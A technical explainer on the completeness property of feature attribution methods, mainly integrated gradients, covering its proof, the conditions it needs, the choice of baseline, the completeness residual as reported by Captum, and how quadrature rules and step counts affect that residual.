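# Completeness checks for attribution methods: whether the scores add up to the change in the output

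## What completeness says and why it holds

A feature attribution method explains one output of a machine-learning model by splitting it among the model's inputs. Suppose the model is a network that takes a photograph and returns a score for "cat". The inputs, or features, are the pixel values. The method gives each one a number, called its attribution, which is positive if the pixel raised the score and negative if it lowered it. Developers use attributions to debug models, and doctors can use them to see which part of a retinal scan led to a diagnosis.

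Attributions are hard to grade, because nobody has a list of the correct ones for a deep network. But many methods come with a promise that anyone can test by addition. Pick a comparison input, the baseline (for photographs, often an all-black image). Run the model on the input and on the baseline, and subtract. The attributions should add up to that difference. This property is completeness. With F for the model, x for the input, x' for the baseline and aᵢ for the attribution of feature i, it reads:

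a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x')

The right-hand side is the output difference. If the network gives the photograph a cat score of 0.92 and the black image 0.02, the pixel attributions must sum to 0.90.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients (IG), the main example of a method that satisfies completeness. IG corrects a fault in a simpler method, the plain gradient, and that fault explains the form IG takes.

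### Why the gradient alone falls short

The gradient of F at an input is a list of slopes, one per feature. The slope for feature i, written ∂F/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes by a tiny amount while the others stay fixed. In a one-pixel example from *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), raising the pixel's red value from 232 to 233 lowers the cat score from 96.5% to 96.4%. Computing the gradient takes little compute because one backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all the pixels.

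In a linear model the slopes are just the coefficients. Multiply each by the change in its feature, add up, and the total is exactly the output difference. Deep networks are not linear, though, and the slope at the input can be a poor guide to what happened on the way there from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network of one variable:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, returns its argument when that is positive and zero otherwise. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 2. Then f(0) = 1 − 1 = 0 and f(2) = 1 − 0 = 1, so the output rises by 1. Since x is the only feature, its score should be 1. But f increases only until x = 1 and is flat after that, so the gradient at x = 2 is 0 and x gets a score of 0. Using the gradient at the baseline also gives the wrong score, because the slope there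 is 1, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in x gives 2, twice the actual change in the output.

The average slope over the whole path does work. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2, and multiplying that by the input's change of 2 gives the output's change of 1.

### Integrated gradients and the proof

IG applies this averaging to every feature at once. Travel in a straight line from the baseline to the input, so that the point a fraction α of the way along is x' + α(x − x'). Average the slope for feature i over all α from 0 to 1, then multiply by the change in that feature:

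IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x' + α(x − x')) dα

An integral over an interval of length 1 is an average, so without the factor in front, each score is an average slope, in units of output per unit of feature. If one feature is an age and another an income, their slopes have different units and adding them makes no sense. The factor turns each term into an amount of output, so the terms can be added. Mucsányi and colleagues remark that the factor seems to spoil a well-motivated formula, but they justify it by the fact that the scores then add up to the change in the output.

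The proof of completeness takes a few lines. Let g(α) = F(x' + α(x − x')), the model's output as a function of the single number α. Then g(0) = F(x') and g(1) = F(x). As α grows, feature i moves at the constant speed xᵢ − x'ᵢ, so by the chain rule

g'(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x' + α(x − x'))

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. On the right, the term for feature i becomes IGᵢ(x). On the left, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives g(1) − g(0). Hence

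Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x')

The proof does not require F to be a neural network. The straight line only keeps the speeds constant, and much the same proof works for curved paths. Software replaces the integral with a finite sum, so the computed scores satisfy the identity only approximately.

The product F = x₁x₂, from (0, 0) to (1, 1), is about the smallest case in which two features have to share credit for a change in output. The path consists of the points (α, α), with α going from 0 to 1. The slope for x₁ is x₂, which equals α on the path and averages 1/2. Since x₁ changes by 1, it receives 1/2. By symmetry x₂ also receives 1/2, so the total is 1, which equals the output difference. Using the slopes at the input (1, 1) instead gives a total of 2, because each slope is 1 and each feature changes by 1. Switching the features off one at a time also gives a total of 2, because setting either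 feature to 0 reduces the product from 1 to 0, so each receives 1.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that for products of powers, IG divides the change in output in proportion to the exponents. In the paper's example, (x₁ − x'₁)¹⁰⁰(x₂ − x'₂) with both features 2 above the baseline, the output changes by 2¹⁰¹, and IG gives 100/101 of that to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂. An even split would also satisfy completeness, which fixes only the total.

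### The conditions on the model

Both steps of the proof, the chain rule and the fundamental theorem, need F to be reasonably smooth, but networks with ReLUs have kinks where no gradient exists. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore state the result for functions that are "differentiable almost everywhere". Their footnote defines this to mean that F is continuous everywhere and that the points where a partial derivative is discontinuous form a set of measure zero, which has no length on a line, no area in a plane, and so on. They add that networks of sigmoids, ReLUs and pooling operators meet this condition. The condition is enough for f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), because its only kink is at x = 1 and a single point does not affect the average gradient.

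With two or more features, the footnote's condition is too weak. A straight line in the plane has no area, so the kinks can form a set of measure zero and still contain the entire path. In an example from Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, the function is max(x₁, x₂) and the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The function has a kink wherever x₁ = x₂, which includes every point on the path, so IG is undefined. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) instead requires the partial derivatives to exist at almost every point on the path.

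That is enough for the attributions to exist, but not quite enough for them to add up to the change in the output. For example, a small network of max and min units can compute the median of three numbers exactly. Suppose the input moves in a straight line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). At any point (α, α, α) on this path, changing one feature alone leaves the median unchanged, because the other two are still equal. All three partial derivatives therefore exist and equal zero along the whole path, so every attribution is zero, even though the output rises from 0 to 1. This happens because partial derivatives describe moves parallel to the axes, while the path runs diagonally. The chain rule connects the two only where F is differentiable in the full sense, meaning that one linear function approximates it in every direction.

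Continuity can also be insufficient, even with a single feature. The Cantor function rises continuously from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so IG gives its input a score of 0 where completeness requires 1. The fundamental theorem needs a stronger property to exclude such cases, absolute continuity, which means that none of a function's change can occur on a set of measure zero.

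Completeness holds if F is Lipschitz around the path (its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input) and differentiable at almost every point of the path. Networks of linear layers, ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling meet the Lipschitz requirement. They fail the differentiability requirement only if a stretch of the path happens to run along a kink in F, which would be a coincidence.

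Such coincidences do occur, for example when a photograph has a patch of uniform colour and the baseline is black. The patch stays uniform all along the path, so neighbouring units in a convolutional layer have equal values, and a max-pooling unit that compares them is tied from start to finish. Automatic differentiation, the procedure that computes gradients in practice, still returns a number at every kink by convention. If max(x₁, x₂) is coded as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, with the usual convention that ReLU has slope 0 at 0, the attributions from (0, 0) to (1, 1) are 0 and 1. Swapping the two features in the code changes them to 1 and 0, and replacing ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation to it, makes them 1/2 each. The split depends on the implementation, but the total is 1 in all three cases.

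*Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient method and deep learning* (2019) develops a set-valued substitute for the gradient that obeys a chain rule along curves, and shows that a wide class of functions with kinks has one. The class includes every Lipschitz function that is semialgebraic, which roughly means that finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities describe its graph. Networks of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling are of this kind. *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields* (2026) explains that, for semialgebraic functions, the output of automatic differentiation is a selection from such a substitute. The proof of completeness needs the gradient to obey a chain rule along the path, so for these networks, the median included, the identity holds for the gradients that software returns, even where it fails for the partial derivatives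 in the textbook sense.

### What the identity is for

Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness a sanity check that a method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting". The modest wording is appropriate because a complete set of attributions assigns the whole output difference, which is a minimum requirement for an explanation of the output.

How much completeness matters depends on how people use the model's score. Sundararajan and colleagues contrast networks whose score is used only to pick the top label with those whose score is used as a number, such as a model that estimates insurance premiums from a customer's credit features. In an invented example, the baseline customer would pay 600 a year and another customer would pay 840, so the attributions should add up to 240. If they add up to only 190, no feature accounts for the other 50, and it is no longer clear what it means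 to tell the customer that late payments cost her 120. If someone only wants to know which pixels counted most towards the label "cat", a shortfall spread evenly over all pixels would be harmless, because the ranking would stay the same.

Their chemistry experiment also depends on completeness, because it reports contributions as percentages, which need a known total. The network predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs together contributed −3%. More generally, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn say that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution, so a score of −0.2 means that the feature lowered the output by 0.2 between the baseline and the input.

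Completeness also ensures that IG avoids a failure of the plain gradient. The Sensitivity(a) axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues requires that if the input and the baseline differ in exactly one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The gradient violates this axiom on f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x gets an attribution of 0. IG always satisfies it because, if only feature k differs, the factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ is zero for every other feature, so their attributions are zero. By completeness, feature k's attribution must then equal F(x) − F(x'), which is not zero.

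Sundararajan and colleagues present this as a consequence of completeness alone. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that it also requires unchanged features to get zero. That is true of IG and of any path method whose path never reverses direction in any feature, but not of attribution methods in general. For example, a method that always gives the whole output difference to feature 1 and zero to the rest satisfies completeness, but it gives feature 2 zero even when only feature 2 has changed.

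(The factor that rescues Sensitivity(a) has a price, which Mucsányi and colleagues point out. With a black baseline, the black pixels of a black camera have not changed and so get zero, although they very likely helped the network to recognise the camera.)

### Why there has to be a baseline

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) gives a short proof that the simpler requirement of having attributions add up to the output itself, with no baseline, conflicts with the natural requirement that a feature with no influence on the output gets zero. (The paper calls the second requirement sensitivity. Other papers call it Sensitivity(b) or the dummy axiom, and it is different from Sensitivity(a).) For a model that returns 5 whatever the input, no feature has any influence, so every attribution is 0 and the sum is 0, but without a baseline the sum would have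 to be 5. With a baseline, the sum only has to equal the difference between the output and the output at the baseline, which is 5 − 5 = 0.

None of the constant model's output can be attributed to its features. The same is true of part of the output in most networks, because they have bias terms, fixed numbers that enter the output regardless of the input. Subtracting the baseline output F(x') removes whatever part of the output was already present at the baseline.

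Sundararajan and colleagues justify the baseline by how people assign blame. When people say that something caused an outcome, they compare the outcome with what would have happened without it, and the baseline represents that absence. For images they suggest a black image, and for text the all-zero embedding vector (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the network). They admit that the zero vector is not a valid input to a text network, but training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, so zero is a reasonable way to represent a word with no importance. They also advise developers to check that the baseline's score is near zero. When it is, the attributions add up to roughly F(x), so we can read them as shares of the output itself.

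The attributions explain the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, so they depend on which baseline is used. In the product example, changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) leaves the baseline output at 0 and the output difference at 1. But x₁ no longer changes, so it gets 0 and x₂ gets the full 1. Some later methods average IG over many baselines instead of using just one. Lundstrom and colleagues note that completeness still holds for these methods, except that the attributions add up to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines.

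## How to compute and read the residual

Software computes IG only approximately, so the attributions rarely add up to the output difference exactly. The residual is the amount by which they miss:

residual = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) − (F(x) − F(x'))

It is positive if the sum is too high and negative if the sum is too low. In the insurance example, where the attributions came to 190 and the premium rose by 240, the residual is −50. To compute it:

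1. Fix the output. F has to be a single number, so for a classifier pick one class, and decide whether to explain its logit (the class score before conversion into a probability) or the probability. Keep the same class for the baseline, even if the model's top class for a black image is a different one.
2. Run the model on the input and on the baseline, and subtract to get F(x) − F(x').
3. Add up the signed attributions over every feature. For a colour photograph that means all three colour channels of every pixel, and for text it means every component of every word's embedding.
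4. Subtract the output difference from the sum.

Step 3 needs the raw attributions, because people often process a heatmap before displaying it, and not all processing preserves the total. Summing the three channels of each pixel preserves it, but taking absolute values or cutting off the largest scores does not. Rescaling the attributions to fit the output difference is worse, because it sets the residual to zero without correcting the errors.

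### Captum's convergence delta

Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods for PyTorch, can carry out steps 2 to 4, but it returns the residual only if the user sets `return_convergence_delta=True`. Captum calls the residual the convergence delta and defines it with the sign used here, as the sum of the attributions minus the output difference. By default, it uses an all-zero baseline and approximates the integral with a weighted sum over 50 points, placed by Gauss-Legendre quadrature.

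A tutorial page, Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, starts with the function ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)). It rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from (0, 0) to (3, 1). The attributions are 1.5 and −0.5, and the delta is 0.000012. (Adding up magnitudes instead would give 2, and an apparent residual of 1.)

Another function in the tutorial, ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), rises from 0 to 2 between (0, 0) and (5, 2). With 100 steps, the attributions are 3.3428 and −1.3371, and the residual is 0.0057. The function is flat for the first third of the path and then has a slope of 1 in x₁ and −1 in x₂, so the exact attributions are 10/3 and −4/3. The score for x₁ is 0.0095 too high and the score for x₂ is 0.0038 too low. These errors partly cancel in the sum, so individual attributions can be further off than the residual, as x₁ is here.

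Captum returns one delta per example, so a batch of 32 images yields 32 numbers. These are best kept separate, or at least averaged as absolute values, because residuals of 0.2 and −0.2 would average to zero. In one of Captum's introductory examples, the attributions for two inputs add up to −3.15 and −5.42, with deltas of 0.00000024 and −0.00000048. PyTorch stores numbers in single precision by default, and the sizes of these deltas are exactly the gaps between neighbouring single-precision numbers around 3.15 and 5.42. Using more steps cannot make a nonzero residual smaller than that gap.

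Two of Captum's options affect what the delta means. Some models take extra arguments that get no attribution, such as the length of a text. Captum correctly holds these at the same values in both runs, since otherwise part of the output difference would belong to no feature. A user can also switch off the factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ to get plain average slopes. Captum can still return a delta in that case, but it is the sum of the slopes minus an output difference, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the integral.

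### Absolute and relative residuals

The delta is in the units of the output, so its size means little unless we know how much the output changed. The tutorial also includes a small classifier with 40 inputs, whose delta of 0.00014 is about one fortieth of the 0.0057 above. But the classifier's attributions add up to only about −0.063. As a share of the output difference, the residual is 0.2% for the classifier and 0.3% for the ReLU function, so the two results are about equally good.

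The relative residual is |residual| / |F(x) − F(x')|. It allows comparisons between models but becomes unreliable when the output difference is close to zero, which happens whenever the evidence for and against a class nearly cancels. In the 40-input classifier, the attribution magnitudes sum to about 0.71, eleven times their net total. If the attributions had cancelled more completely, the relative residual would have risen sharply without any of them becoming less accurate.

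An invented batch of three examples shows what this does to an average:

| Example | Output difference | Residual | Relative residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| B | 0.600 | −0.003 | 0.5% |
| C | 0.001 | 0.002 | 200% |

The mean of the last column is 67%, although C has the smallest residual of the three. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, avoid the problem by adding up before dividing. They take the total absolute residual of a batch over its total absolute output difference:

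Σ |residual| / Σ |F(x) − F(x')|

For the three examples, this ratio is 0.009 / 1.501, or 0.6%. Forecasters call it the weighted absolute percentage error. It equals the average of the relative residuals with each example weighted by its output difference, so C has little effect on it.

The batch ratio is suited to judging how well the integration works over a whole dataset, but not to explaining why C in particular differs from its baseline. The residual for C is twice the change its attributions are supposed to explain, and the batch ratio hides this. For a single example with a tiny output difference, it is more useful to compare the residual with the sum of the attributions' magnitudes, which shows whether the residual is small relative to the scores.

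Michiels and colleagues needed these measurements because their method, Causal IG, adds a new source of error. It credits a feature for its effect through other features. In their biological data, a gene that regulates others gets some of the credit for the genes it switches on. The attributions still add up to the output difference in theory, but the method has to estimate some of the path's derivatives from differences between neighbouring points, whereas ordinary IG uses exact values.

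On synthetic data with 100 to 1,000 features, using 100 steps, the batch ratio was between 0.14% and 0.20% for causal IG and between 0.000005% and 0.000009% for ordinary IG. The ratio for ordinary IG is so small because the model being explained was a Lasso regression, which is linear. Its slopes are the same everywhere on the path, so ordinary IG is exact with even one step and only rounding error remains. The figures fairly measure the error that the causal version adds, but they don't show how large the residual of ordinary IG would be on a neural network.

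In the paper's data on blood cells, a network predicts from the activity of 6,941 genes whether a cell had been exposed to interferon-β, a signalling protein of the immune system. Output differences near zero are more common here, so Michiels and colleagues report only absolute residuals. The median was 0.0675 for causal IG and 0.0033 for ordinary IG. Whether 0.0675 is large depends on the output. It would be nearly seven percentage points of a probability, but less than 1% of a logit difference of 10. The largest residual was about 900,000 times the smallest for causal IG and about 210,000 times for ordinary IG, so the cells with the largest residuals need to be checked separately.

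### How small is small enough

The usual starting point is a remark by Sundararajan and colleagues that 20 to 300 steps are enough in practice to approximate the integral "within 5%". They advise developers to check that the attributions approximately add up and to increase the number of steps if they don't. The 5% describes the accuracy they got on their networks and is not a pass mark they propose. Captum's code for IG doesn't set one either. It returns the delta, and the user decides whether it is small enough.

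No single threshold suits every use, so a sensible rule is to ask for a residual well below the smallest attribution that anyone will interpret. In the chemistry experiment, bonded pairs of atoms got 46% of the score and all other pairs got −3%. A residual of 5% would hardly matter for the first figure, but it is larger than the second and could change its sign. In the insurance example, a residual of 5% would be 12 out of 240. The company could still tell the customer that late payments cost her roughly 120, but it should not itemise a feature that cost her 10.

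Errors in the scores matter less when only the ranking of features is used. Michiels and colleagues argue that their residuals are unlikely to affect their results, because all their evaluation metrics depend only on the order of the features. This is plausible, since a small error spread over thousands of genes would leave the order mostly intact. But the residual measures only the net error, so errors that cancel in the sum could swap two genes with similar scores without changing the residual.

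When the check is used to catch bugs, the tolerance also depends on the model. A residual of 1% suggests a bug if the model is linear, because the integration then has no approximation error. For a deep network with 50 integration steps, the same residual may be approximation error, which shrinks as the number of steps grows.

### Logits and probabilities

A classifier offers at least two outputs to explain, and they can lead to very different attributions. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give an example for DeepLIFT, their method for passing differences from a baseline back through a network layer by layer. The model is

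o = σ(x₁ + x₂)

where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(y) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʸ), which turns a logit y into a probability. The baseline is (0, 0), where the logit is 0 and the probability is 0.5. At (100, 0), the probability is practically 1. Only x₁ has changed, so x₁ gets the whole increase of 0.5. At (100, 100), the probability is still practically 1, and the two inputs now share the same 0.5. (The paper's first point is (50, 0), which gives the same attributions. Its text also puts the output at (100, 100) close to 0, evidently a slip for 1.)

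| Input | Output explained | Output difference | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 0) | logit | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| (100, 0) | probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (100, 100) | logit | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| (100, 100) | probability | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

IG gives the same numbers. All four rows satisfy completeness, so the check can't show which output to choose. But x₁ has the same value in all four, and its score for the probability halves only because x₂ also contributes. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading for comparing scores across inputs, so they compute contributions to the logit instead.

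With more than two classes, a feature can get a nonzero attribution for a class's logit without changing that class's probability. The softmax function, which converts the logits of all classes into probabilities, gives the same result if every logit rises by the same amount, so a feature that adds 5 to every logit gets an attribution of 5 for "cat" but doesn't change the probability of "cat". Shrikumar and colleagues subtract a feature's average contribution over all classes from its contribution to each class, which leaves 0 in this example. The completeness check then has to compare the sum of the new scores with the change in the cat logit minus the average change over all the logits.

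The probability is still the natural choice where people act on it, for instance if a doctor quotes a patient's risk as 90%. But its change from baseline to input is near zero more often than the logit's. Suppose the logit rises from 5 at the baseline to 15 at the input, a change of 10. The probability then rises from 0.9933 to just under 1, a change of 0.0067. A residual of 0.001 is 0.01% of the change in the logit but 15% of the change in the probability, so a residual means little unless the output is named. Correct attributions for the logit will fail the check if their sum is compared with the change in probability.

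### When the baseline is a distribution

Some methods, such as expected gradients, average IG over many baselines, usually examples from the training data, so the scores must sum to F(x) minus the mean baseline output. This mean generally differs from the output at the average baseline. For example, let F(x) = x², with baselines 0 and 2 and an input of 3. IG gives 9 for the first baseline and 5 for the second, so the average is 7. The mean baseline output is (0 + 4)/2 = 2, so the total should be 9 − 2 = 7, which matches. The average baseline is 1, where the output is also 1, so comparing the score with 9 − 1 = 8 would give a false residual of −1.

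Random sampling adds noise to the check. To save computation, expected gradients can evaluate the gradient at one random point between each baseline and the input. For F(x) = x² with a baseline of 0 and an input of 3, the slope at the point 3α is 6α, where α is random between 0 and 1. Multiplying the slope by the change of 3 gives 18α, so a single draw can give anything from 0 to 18, although the average is the correct 9. A large residual after a few draws is expected, and the remedy is more draws. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (Lelièvre and Chen, 2024) uses 32 random baselines with 32 steps each, or 1,024 gradients per input.

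The residual isolates the integration error if the comparison uses the mean output over the baselines actually drawn. Using the mean over the whole dataset adds a second error, because the drawn baselines may not be representative.

Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, replace both ends of the path with distributions. Their method, Reveal-IG, starts from a broad spread of possible inputs and narrows it gradually around the one to be explained, attributing the change in the model's expected output along the way. For images, every colour value starts as random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 (in normalised units) and ends as the actual value plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. The residual, which they call the completeness gap and report without its sign, is therefore

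| Σ aᵢ − (expected output at the end − expected output at the start) |

This formula does not include F(x), the output on the clean image. Suppose a class has a logit of 10 on the clean image, and its average logit is 9.5 with the final noise and 0.5 at the start. The attributions should add up to 9.5 − 0.5 = 9. Checking them against 10 − 0.5 would show a shortfall of 0.5 that more computation cannot remove. One variant of the method allows a discrepancy of this size, because it picks, for each image, the largest final noise that keeps the expected logit at 95% or more of its clean value. For tabular data, the starting point also needs care, because the starting distribution, and therefore the expected output, differs slightly between examples.

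Expected outputs have to be estimated from random samples, so closing the gap takes a lot of computation. Murphy and Shrestha studied how the gap shrinks with computation on eight photographs, using the image classifier ResNet-50, and on 20 examples from a dataset of Californian house prices. In their main experiments, they use 50 steps with 10 samples each for images, which takes 500 gradients instead of the 50 for ordinary IG. An attribution for ResNet-50 then takes about 1.1 seconds instead of 165 milliseconds, roughly seven times as long. For tabular data, they use 40 steps with 40 samples each. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, this takes about 1.5 seconds, roughly 1,000 times as long as the 1 to 3 milliseconds for ordinary IG.

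More steps make the integral more accurate but don't reduce sampling noise. That noise falls with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. The two expected outputs in the formula are also sample averages, and if they are noisy, the gap can be large even when the attributions are accurate. Using many more samples for these averages than for the attributions adds little compute, because it requires only forward runs of the model at the two ends of the path.

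## How the step count and the quadrature rule set the residual

To approximate the integral in IG, software needs a quadrature rule, a recipe for choosing the points on the path, α₁ to αₘ, and their weights, w₁ to wₘ, which add up to 1. The computed attribution of feature i is then

âᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × Σₖ wₖ × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x' + αₖ(x − x'))

The number of points m is the step count. Each point needs one forward and one backward pass through the model, so m determines the amount of computation. Sundararajan and colleagues place the points at 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1, and give each the weight 1/m. This is the right-endpoint rule, which divides the path into m equal steps and uses the gradient at the right-hand end of each.

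### The residual is the error of a single integral

As in the proof of completeness, let g(α) = F(x' + α(x − x')). Its slope, s(α) = g'(α), is the sum over all features of the gradient times the change in the feature. Adding up the computed attributions therefore gives a weighted sum of values of s:

Σᵢ âᵢ = Σₖ wₖ s(αₖ)

The output difference is the exact integral of s from 0 to 1, so

residual = Σₖ wₖ s(αₖ) − ∫₀¹ s(α) dα

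This is the quadrature error for s. IG approximates a separate integral for each of the 150,528 features in a 224 × 224-pixel colour photograph, but the residual depends only on s, a function of one variable.

In *A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove this equality for the right-endpoint rule and a continuously differentiable F. The proof also works for any other rule that uses the same points and weights for every feature. It extends to ReLU networks wherever exact completeness holds, because it uses smoothness only to show that s integrates to the output difference.

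Each feature has its own quadrature error, and the residual is the sum of these errors. The errors can cancel, so *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (Swain and Singhi, 2024) calls the residual a lower bound on the true error.

Recomputing the attributions with more points can show whether the individual scores have converged. *Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling* (2026) applies this test in addition to the completeness check. It compares the attributions from 16 and 32 points and accepts them if their absolute differences add up to no more than about 0.1% of the total absolute attribution. Otherwise, it goes on to 64 or 128 points. The paper records four computations, three with 32 points and one with 64, and all had residuals below 0.00001.

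### Five rules and their errors

The table below compares five common rules, each with m gradient evaluations. The last column gives the residual at m = 5 for a smooth test function, F(x) = eˣ, whose output changes by 1.718 from x = 0 to x = 1.

| Rule | Points | Weights | Error for smooth s | Residual for eˣ, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0, 1/m, …, (m − 1)/m | equal | order 1/m | −0.166 |
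| Right | 1/m, 2/m, …, 1 | equal | order 1/m | 0.178 |
| Midpoint | 1/(2m), 3/(2m), …, (2m − 1)/(2m) | equal | order 1/m² | −0.0029 |
| Trapezoid | 0, 1/(m − 1), …, 1 | equal, but half as much at the two ends | order 1/m² | 0.0089 |
| Gauss-Legendre | roots of a Legendre polynomial | unequal | exponential decay if s is analytic | about −7 × 10⁻¹³ |

The error of the one-sided rules follows from a short Taylor expansion. Take a single step of the left rule, from a to a + h, where h = 1/m. Near a, the slope is approximately

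s(α) ≈ s(a) + (α − a) s'(a)

Integrating this over the step gives h s(a) + h² s'(a)/2. The left rule keeps only h s(a), so its error on the step is about −h² s'(a)/2. To add up the m steps, note that the terms h s'(a) sum to roughly the integral of s', which is s(1) − s(0). Hence

left rule: residual ≈ −(s(1) − s(0)) / (2m)

right rule: residual ≈ (s(1) − s(0)) / (2m)

For a strict bound, let M be the largest value of |s'| on the path. The error on each step is then at most Mh²/2, so the residual of either rule is at most M/(2m). Doubling the number of steps halves this bound. Swain and Singhi derive a similar estimate for steps of unequal length, ½ Σ |s'(αₖ)| (αₖ₊₁ − αₖ)², and use it to choose the points.

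The two approximations also give the sign of the residual. If the output climbs steeply near the baseline and levels off near the input, s(1) is smaller than s(0), so the right rule's total is too low and the left rule's is too high.

The trapezoid rule is the average of the left and right rules on the same steps, so their first-order errors cancel. With m points, and therefore m − 1 steps, the remaining error is about (s'(1) − s'(0)) / (12(m − 1)²). The midpoint rule uses the gradient in the middle of each step. If s is rising, this value is too high for the first half of the step and too low for the second half. These errors nearly cancel, leaving about −(s'(1) − s'(0)) / (24m²). With either rule, using ten times as many points reduces the error roughly a hundredfold.

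Switching from the right rule to the trapezoid rule on the same steps requires only one more gradient, at the baseline. Xplique, an open-source attribution library, uses the trapezoid rule with 50 steps by default. According to *SyReNN* (2021), the official IG code also switched to the trapezoid rule after exact computations showed that its earlier sampling was too inaccurate.

Gauss-Legendre quadrature, Captum's default, chooses the weights as well as the points. That gives it 2m numbers to set, and with them it can integrate every polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly. The points are the roots of the Legendre polynomial Pₘ, which has degree m and is orthogonal to every polynomial of lower degree, meaning that the product of the two integrates to zero. Now take any polynomial p of degree at most 2m − 1 and divide it by Pₘ:

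p = qPₘ + r

Both q and r have degree below m. The term qPₘ integrates to zero. It also adds nothing to the weighted sum, because Pₘ is zero at every quadrature point. Only r remains, and for m points some set of weights always integrates every polynomial of degree below m exactly.

On the interval from −1 to 1, *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) gives the weight of the point tⱼ as

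wⱼ = 2 / ((1 − tⱼ²) [P'ₘ(tⱼ)]²)

Replacing each tⱼ with (tⱼ + 1)/2 and halving the weights adapts the rule to the path. With m = 1, the only point is the middle of the path, so this is the midpoint rule. With m = 2, the points are 0.211 and 0.789, each with weight 1/2.

When s is not a polynomial, the error depends on its 2m-th derivative. If s is analytic (equal to its Taylor series around every point), the error shrinks like ρ⁻²ᵐ for some ρ greater than 1, as *Spline-Based Boundary Representations for Sparse View Reconstruction and Simulation Using Isogeometric Analysis* (2026) notes. The size of ρ depends on how far s can be extended into the complex plane before reaching a singularity. The function eˣ has no singularity, so five points are enough to bring the error far below single-precision rounding error.

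### A product of two features

For F = x₁x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output a fraction α of the way along the path is α², so s(α) = 2α. The right rule gives

(1/m) × (2/m + 4/m + … + 2m/m) = (m + 1)/m

The output difference is 1, so the residual with m steps is exactly 1/m. At 50 steps it is 0.02, or 2%, and each feature gets 0.51 instead of 0.50. Reducing the residual to 0.01% would take 10,000 steps.

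The midpoint rule has no error here with any number of steps, because s is a straight line. With one step, it evaluates the gradient at (1/2, 1/2), where both slopes are 1/2, and each feature gets its exact share. One-point Gauss-Legendre quadrature is the same calculation as the one-step midpoint rule. The trapezoid rule is also exact with two gradients, one at each end of the path.

Even for this function, which is about as simple as a nonlinear model can be, the right rule with 50 gradients is less accurate than the midpoint rule with one. A 2% residual at 50 steps can therefore occur with correct code and a smooth model, and changing the rule can reduce it with far less computation than adding steps.

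### Kinks

The error orders in the table assume that s is smooth, but in a ReLU network the gradient jumps whenever the path crosses a kink. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from 0 to 2, s drops from 2 to 0 at the kink halfway along the path. Software normally returns a gradient of 0 at the kink itself.

Under the right-endpoint rule, each point before the kink adds 2/m to the total. With nine steps, four points lie before the kink, so the total is 8/9 and the residual is −0.11. With ten steps, the fifth point lands exactly on the kink and contributes nothing. Four points still count, but each has a smaller weight, so the total falls to 8/10 and the residual nearly doubles to −0.20. With 50 steps, 24 points count and the residual is −0.04.

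In general, the residual of the right rule is −1/m when m is odd and −2/m when m is even. The other rules have the same kind of dependence on m:

| m | Right | Midpoint | Gauss-Legendre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −0.111 | −0.111 | −0.165 |
| 10 | −0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| 49 | −0.020 | −0.020 | −0.032 |
| 50 | −0.040 | 0 | 0 |

The residuals are zero only because the kink happens to be exactly in the middle of the path, so a symmetric rule with an even number of points puts half its weight on each side. With an odd number, the middle point lands on the kink and its weight is lost. Gauss-Legendre quadrature loses the most weight because its points are sparser in the middle of the path than at the ends. With m points, its middle point has a weight of about π/(2m), or 57% more than the 1/m of an evenly spaced rule.

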